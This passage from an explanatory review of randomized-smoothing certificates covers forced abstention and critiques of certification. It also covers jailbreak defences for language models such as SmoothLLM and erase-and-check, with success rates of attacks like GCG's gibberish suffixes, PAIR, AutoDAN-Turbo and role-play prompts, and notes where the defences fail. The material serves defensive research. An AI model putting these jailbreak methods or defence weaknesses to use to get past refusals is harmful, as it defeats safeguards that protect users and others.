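An attacker who can't change the answer may still be able to make the system abstain. At the edge of an image's certified ball, the winning share may be barely above half, in which case the system abstains almost every time, compared with 1% to 12% of the time on ordinary ImageNet images. This may not matter much for sorting photographs, but in a car's obstacle detector, failing to answer could be as dangerous as answering wrongly.

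If the system instead certifies the smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead, the loss depends on the number of copies. With two classes and a failure probability of 0.001, the winner needs 67 votes out of 100, 553 out of 1,000 or 5,165 out of 10,000. To keep the abstention rate near 1%, its true share must be at least about 77%, 59% or 53%. By the two-class formula, the share stays above a level s for every perturbation shorter than

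σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(s))

where p is the share at the original input. Protection against forced abstention therefore ends about 0.7σ, 0.2σ or 0.07σ inside the certified radius, so using more copies recovers most of the loss.

A system could save time by starting with 100 copies and adding more only when the vote is close. But an attacker can deliberately make the vote close, and reliably settling a vote with a 51% share takes roughly 80,000 copies. The two-stage version of the proxy certificate has a similar weakness, because an attacker can trigger the full certificate by making the proxy reject an answer.

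### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security and may even harm it. They point out that a certificate can't show whether an input has been attacked, because an adversarial example can have a certified radius too. They imagine a classifier that gives every input the same class with an expectation of 0.75, which would certify every input but be useless.

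A certificate limits what an attack can have achieved, though it can't detect one. If the smoothed classifier is right on the original input and wrong on the attacked one, the certified radius around the attacked input can't exceed the length of the perturbation, because the original lies that far away and gets a different answer. So attackers who can't move inputs by more than 0.5 can't have changed an answer certified at a larger radius. Cullen and colleagues accept that a bounded attacker can't change an answer with a large enough certificate, but object that the answer may still be wrong. Certified accuracy on labelled data partly addresses this objection, since a classifier that always gives the same answer would score only 10% on CIFAR-10. However, it doesn't show which individual answers are wrong.

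Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates help attackers. A radius shows where no adversarial example can be, so an attacker can search elsewhere, and they cite their own earlier work on attacks guided in this way. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access, but this offers little protection against an attacker who has the weights and can compute the radius. The guarantee still holds when the attacker knows the radius. The attacker must still make a perturbation at least that long, though finding one may take less effort.

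More seriously, real attackers don't have to keep to the norm limit in the certificate. They can rotate an image, or change every pixel slightly when the certificate limits only the l2 length of the change. Cullen and colleagues add that current radii are often too small to rule out even imperceptible changes. A certificate does define exactly which changes it covers, unlike a defence tested only against known attacks, but it gives no guarantee outside that limit, so this part of their criticism largely holds.

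Other premises concern the people who would choose and run these systems. Papers rarely compare time, memory and parallel computation across different kinds of certificate, and VNN-COMP, a competition for verifying neural networks, covers neither smoothing nor Lipschitz networks. Results on standard datasets may not carry over to other data, and a radius of 2 means little to users who don't know how far apart their own classes are. Better testing could fix all of these problems without changing the theorems. Cullen and colleagues also want shared code with systematic checks of both programs and proofs, as in OpenDP, a library for differential privacy, and the errors with filtered votes are a good reason to do this.

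Finally, Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "certified" will make organisations complacent, so that they neglect other safeguards and end up with "security theater". To the objection that partial protection is still better than none, they reply that a false sense of security could outweigh the benefit. Whether it does depends on how organisations behave. The paper supports its prediction with an analogy to privacy guarantees that companies use as advertising, but presents no observations of organisations that have deployed certified classifiers.

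## Does smoothing carry over to language models and other systems?

Gaussian noise suits images because pixel values, unlike words, can change by small amounts. Smoothing a text therefore needs a different kind of noise. Some methods delete random words or replace them with a blank symbol, which is called masking. Others change random characters.

One can also add Gaussian noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model converts its input into. The Gaussian theorem then applies, but its radius is a distance between embeddings. If replacing one word moves its embedding by up to D, replacing r words can move the whole input by D√r. A certified radius of R therefore covers only (R/D)² replaced words.

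For masked or changed text, the usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length differ.

### A certificate from masked words

Suppose a defence masks each word independently with probability m, classifies the result, and takes a vote over many masked copies. An attacker replaces r words. Now apply the same mask to the original and the altered text. With probability m^r, the mask hides every replaced word, so the two masked copies are identical and get the same class. The votes can differ only in the remaining cases, so a class with vote share p keeps at least

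p − (1 − m^r)

of the votes. It keeps its majority if m^r > 3/2 − p.

With a 99% vote and m = 0.9, this guarantees that replacing any six words won't change the answer, however long the text is. If m is one half or less, even a unanimous vote guarantees nothing, because a single replaced word is visible in at least half of the copies. Any guarantee therefore requires the classifier to work with less than half of the text. That may be enough to tell whether a film review is favourable, but rarely to answer a question.

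Sampling adds to the cost. At the usual failure probability of 0.001, certifying six words takes at least 217 copies, all in agreement.

The same bound holds if the defence deletes words without leaving a gap. In that case r can also count words the attacker inserts or removes, since deleting an inserted word leaves the text as if it had never been inserted.

Erase-and-check, a defence from 2023, gets its guarantee by deleting text, without using randomness. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) explain in *Breaking the Assumptions* that it removes up to d tokens (words or pieces of words) from the end of a prompt, one at a time, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If the filter flags any version as harmful, the defence blocks the prompt. When an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the filter catches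 it at least as often as it would without the attack. The certified detection rates were 92% with one filter and 99% with another. The guarantee doesn't limit how many harmless prompts the defence blocks.

### SmoothLLM

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. One attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to find a string of apparent gibberish that jailbreaks the model when added to a request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that these strings are fragile. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama 2, two open models, but changing a tenth of the characters in the added string could cut these rates to below 1%.

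Their defence works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the prompt, usually ten or fewer, and change a share q of the characters in each at random.
2. Have the language model answer every copy.
3. Have a judge, either another program or another model, label each answer as a jailbreak or not.
4. Take a majority vote over the labels, and return a random answer whose label agrees with the result.

The guarantee rests on an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues call an added string k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and succeeds otherwise. Let a be the probability that the random changes alter at least k characters of the string. The defence then succeeds with probability

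Σ C(N, t)·a^t·(1 − a)^(N−t), summed over all t from N/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. For a prompt of 168 characters, of which the attacker added 95, changing 10% alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the added string. If k = 8, a single copy stops the attack about 78% of the time and a vote over ten copies about 99% of the time. (The paper's printed formula for a miscounts the ways of choosing characters, and would give a value close to zero here.)

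Unlike a certified radius, SmoothLLM's formula covers only attacks whose fragility is already known. If an attacker finds a string that still works after more of its characters are changed, voting can be less effective than using a single copy. When each copy stops the attack only 40% of the time, a vote over ten copies stops it 37% of the time. The masking argument doesn't help either, because at q = 10% about nine in ten of the attacker's characters remain unchanged in each copy.

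In the original tests, random swaps with more than six copies cut GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. With only two copies, the rates were 13.9% and 3.1% respectively. Against PAIR, in which another language model writes fluent prompts, the defence cut the success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues also attacked a differentiable imitation of the defence and tried the resulting prompts on the real one. These worked no better than ordinary GCG, though a stronger attack on the real defence might exist.

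The defence also made answers to ordinary questions worse. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna.

### What does a vote over answers decide?

Voting on class labels is simple because two labels either match or don't, but ten good answers to the same question may not share a single sentence. SmoothLLM therefore votes on whether a judge classifies each answer as a jailbreak.

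The masking certificate holds for any base classifier, so it applies to a language model and a judge treated together as a two-class classifier. It guarantees only the judge's majority label, so the wording and accuracy of the answer can still change. The judge may also be wrong. At high noise levels, the models often replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and Robey and colleagues report that several common judges count such replies as jailbreaks.

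A harmful answer can also get through when the vote is right. Suppose four of ten answers are harmful and the judge labels one of them harmless. The majority vote is still correctly "no jailbreak", so the defence returns one of the seven answers labelled harmless, with a one in seven chance of returning the harmful one.

Robey and colleagues also describe a variant that avoids the loss of quality by answering the unmodified prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. But the vote also finds no jailbreak when the random changes have disabled an attack, and answering the unmodified prompt would then produce the harmful answer. The paper reports that this variant is about as robust as the original, so the experiments may have used a different rule from the printed one.

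### A more realistic assumption

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption of k-instability on Vicuna and Llama 2. They found that attack success declines gradually as more characters change. For random swaps on Llama 2, they fit the curve

0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which is about 4% at k = 6 and never falls below 1.3%. They therefore allow a share ε of the copies with at least k changed characters to remain successful jailbreaks. With k = 6 and ε = 5%, they calculate that ten copies are typically enough to stop at least 95% of attacks.

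This is closer to the measurements, but the curve is an average over many prompts, and the formula for the vote requires the success rate for each prompt. If every attack succeeds on 5% of copies, a vote over ten copies lets an attack through about three times in a million. If instead 5% of attacks succeed on every copy and the rest succeed on none, the average is the same, but the vote lets 5% of attacks through. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence.

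### Rewriting the prompt

Random character changes damage the request as well as the attack. SemanticSmooth (*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, 2024) instead votes over versions of the prompt that keep its meaning, such as paraphrases, summaries and translations. A small network can learn which kind of rewriting to use for each prompt.

In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) change random characters or words in copies of the prompt, then have each copy rewritten into normal text, much as denoised smoothing cleans an image before classification. If the model complies with most of the rewritten copies, the system answers the original prompt.

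Their tests include AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that combines several persuasion strategies, and an adaptive version of PAIR that targets the defended system. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, the newest model they tested, were:

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Adaptive PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 32% | – | 60% | 61.6% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 28% | 53% | 31.3% |
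| Erase-and-check | 10.3% | 6% | 6% | 34% | 34.4% |
| SemanticSmooth, learned choice | 2.4% | 14% | 16% | 46% | 56.2% |
| Disrupt and rectify, learned choice | 1.0% | 10% | 12% | 38% | 58.0% |

SmoothLLM halved the model's ability to follow harmless instructions and gave little protection against fluent attacks. Rewriting kept most of that ability and stopped more attacks, but AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded more than a third of the time. The adaptive test did little to weaken any of the defences, but it covered only PAIR, and an adaptive AutoDAN-Turbo might weaken them more.

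The "guarantee" in the paper's title is again conditional. It requires a single copy to produce a refusal with probability at least

½ + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N))

where ε is now the permitted failure rate of the vote. For ten copies and ε = 5%, that is 89%. Zheng Lin and colleagues call this bound tight, but an exact calculation shows that 70% is enough. In either case, nothing in the theorem prevents an attacker from finding a prompt that gets fewer refusals.

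### Fluent prompts on newer models

Pratap and colleagues collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Such a prompt might set up a role-play or a hypothetical scenario. Its effect comes from its overall meaning, so changing a few characters does little, and a faithful paraphrase preserves the attack along with the request. Four of the models refused all 100 prompts when undefended, so most of the evidence comes from the other two:

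| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| SemanticSmooth | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Masking, then filling the gaps | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

The perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as the gibberish GCG produces. It did not flag any of these prompts, so it can't have protected the models. Yet the success rate on Phi-4 was 11% with the filter and 24% without it, so differences of 13 points can evidently arise in this experiment without any working defence. Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM is therefore weak evidence that SmoothLLM makes attacks more successful, although Pratap and colleagues attribute the rise to it.

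Neither SmoothLLM nor SemanticSmooth gave reliable protection against these prompts. The prompts weren't adapted to the defences, so an attacker who adapted them might succeed more often. Pratap and colleagues did not measure the defences' effect on harmless requests.

### Network traffic written out as text

Gaussian noise works more naturally when a language model's input starts out as numbers. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, uses two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, to recognise attacks on computer networks. A program measures features of the traffic, such as packet sizes and port numbers, and writes them as text for the model to classify. Li adds the noise to the numbers before they are converted to text, so the conversion and the model together form the base classifier and the Gaussian theorem applies unchanged.

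The noise affects only features an attacker can set directly (14 of 25 in one dataset), so the certificate covers only changes to those features. As with images, the base classifier had to learn from noisy data. At σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.05, noise training raised certified accuracy on two datasets from 14–57% to 68–100%. On a third dataset, certified accuracy after the same training was only 4% for Llama 3 and 10% for Qwen3, but doubling the number of noisy copies raised these figures to 76% and 69%.

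Limiting the noise to the attacker's features made less difference once a model was trained with noise on all features. With Llama 3 on the first dataset, a model trained with noise on only the attacker's features had a certified accuracy of 76% with that noise and 4% with noise on all features. A second model, trained with noise on all features, reached 57%. On another dataset, the second model did better than the first, at 99% against 82%.

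An attacker who can change each of 14 features by 0.05 can move the input an l2 distance of 0.19. At that radius, certified accuracy on the first dataset was 69% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen3, based on only 160 samples. The certificate also doesn't cover some easy changes, such as switching a yes-or-no flag. That moves the input by 1, but a unanimous vote over Li's 200 copies certifies a radius of at most 0.46 at σ = 0.25.

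Li also attacked the smoothed classifiers, which kept between 91% and 100% of their correct answers. This is very weak evidence of robustness, because the attacks targeted a different classifier, made of decision trees, and Li then transferred them to the smoothed ones. Shafahi and colleagues showed with noise-trained digit classifiers that a network can withstand transferred attacks and still fail when the attacker uses the network's own weights. Li's percentages are also inflated relative to certified accuracy, because they exclude samples the classifier got wrong before the attack. Li presents the test only as a consistency check.

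### Agents that act over many steps

An attacker who disturbs a robot's camera can do so at every step and adjust each disturbance to what the robot has just done. Policy smoothing, which Kumar, Levine and Feizi introduced in 2021, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation the agent receives. Suppose the agent completes its task with probability p when nobody attacks it. If the squared lengths of all the perturbations in an episode add up to at most B², it still succeeds with probability at least

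Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

The ordinary theorem requires the attacker to fix the whole perturbation in advance, so applying it to all the observations joined together does not prove this result. A two-step episode shows why the result still holds. Suppose the attacker uses a perturbation of length a in the first step, leaving length b for the second, with a² + b² = B². If the agent would succeed from that point with probability p₁ without a second perturbation, the second perturbation can lower this probability no further than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − b/σ). Shifting one additional Gaussian variable by b would have the same effect. Both steps together are therefore no worse than a single shift of length B chosen in advance. Repeating the argument covers longer episodes.

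The guarantee weakens over long episodes because the total l2 length of the perturbations grows with the square root of the number of steps, just as the l2 length of an l∞ perturbation grows with the number of pixels. With p = 99%, σ = 0.2 and a perturbation of length 0.05 at every step, the agent's guaranteed minimum success rate falls from 91% over 16 steps to 43% over 100.

### Predictions with several likely outcomes

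Some models predict numbers, and their output may itself be random. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car at a junction that may either turn at once or wait. Averaging the predictions over noisy inputs produces a path between the two, which the car would never take.

Their method sorts the predictions for the noisy copies into clusters, discards extreme values within each cluster and averages the rest. It then picks one of these averages at random, with probability equal to its cluster's share of the copies. The guarantee comes from applying the Gaussian theorem to each cluster. For every input within distance r, it gives a minimum probability that the output falls inside a set of regions, with at most one region per cluster. It doesn't establish that those regions contain the right answer.

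In a driving simulator, clustering brought the predicted paths 27% closer on average to the true distribution than the previous smoothing method did, measured by the Wasserstein distance (the average distance one distribution has to move to match another). For a small drone that could fly round obstacles by different routes, clustering reduced the collision rate by 90%. Both gains are empirical. The theorem covers one prediction at a time, so it doesn't guarantee a safe flight.
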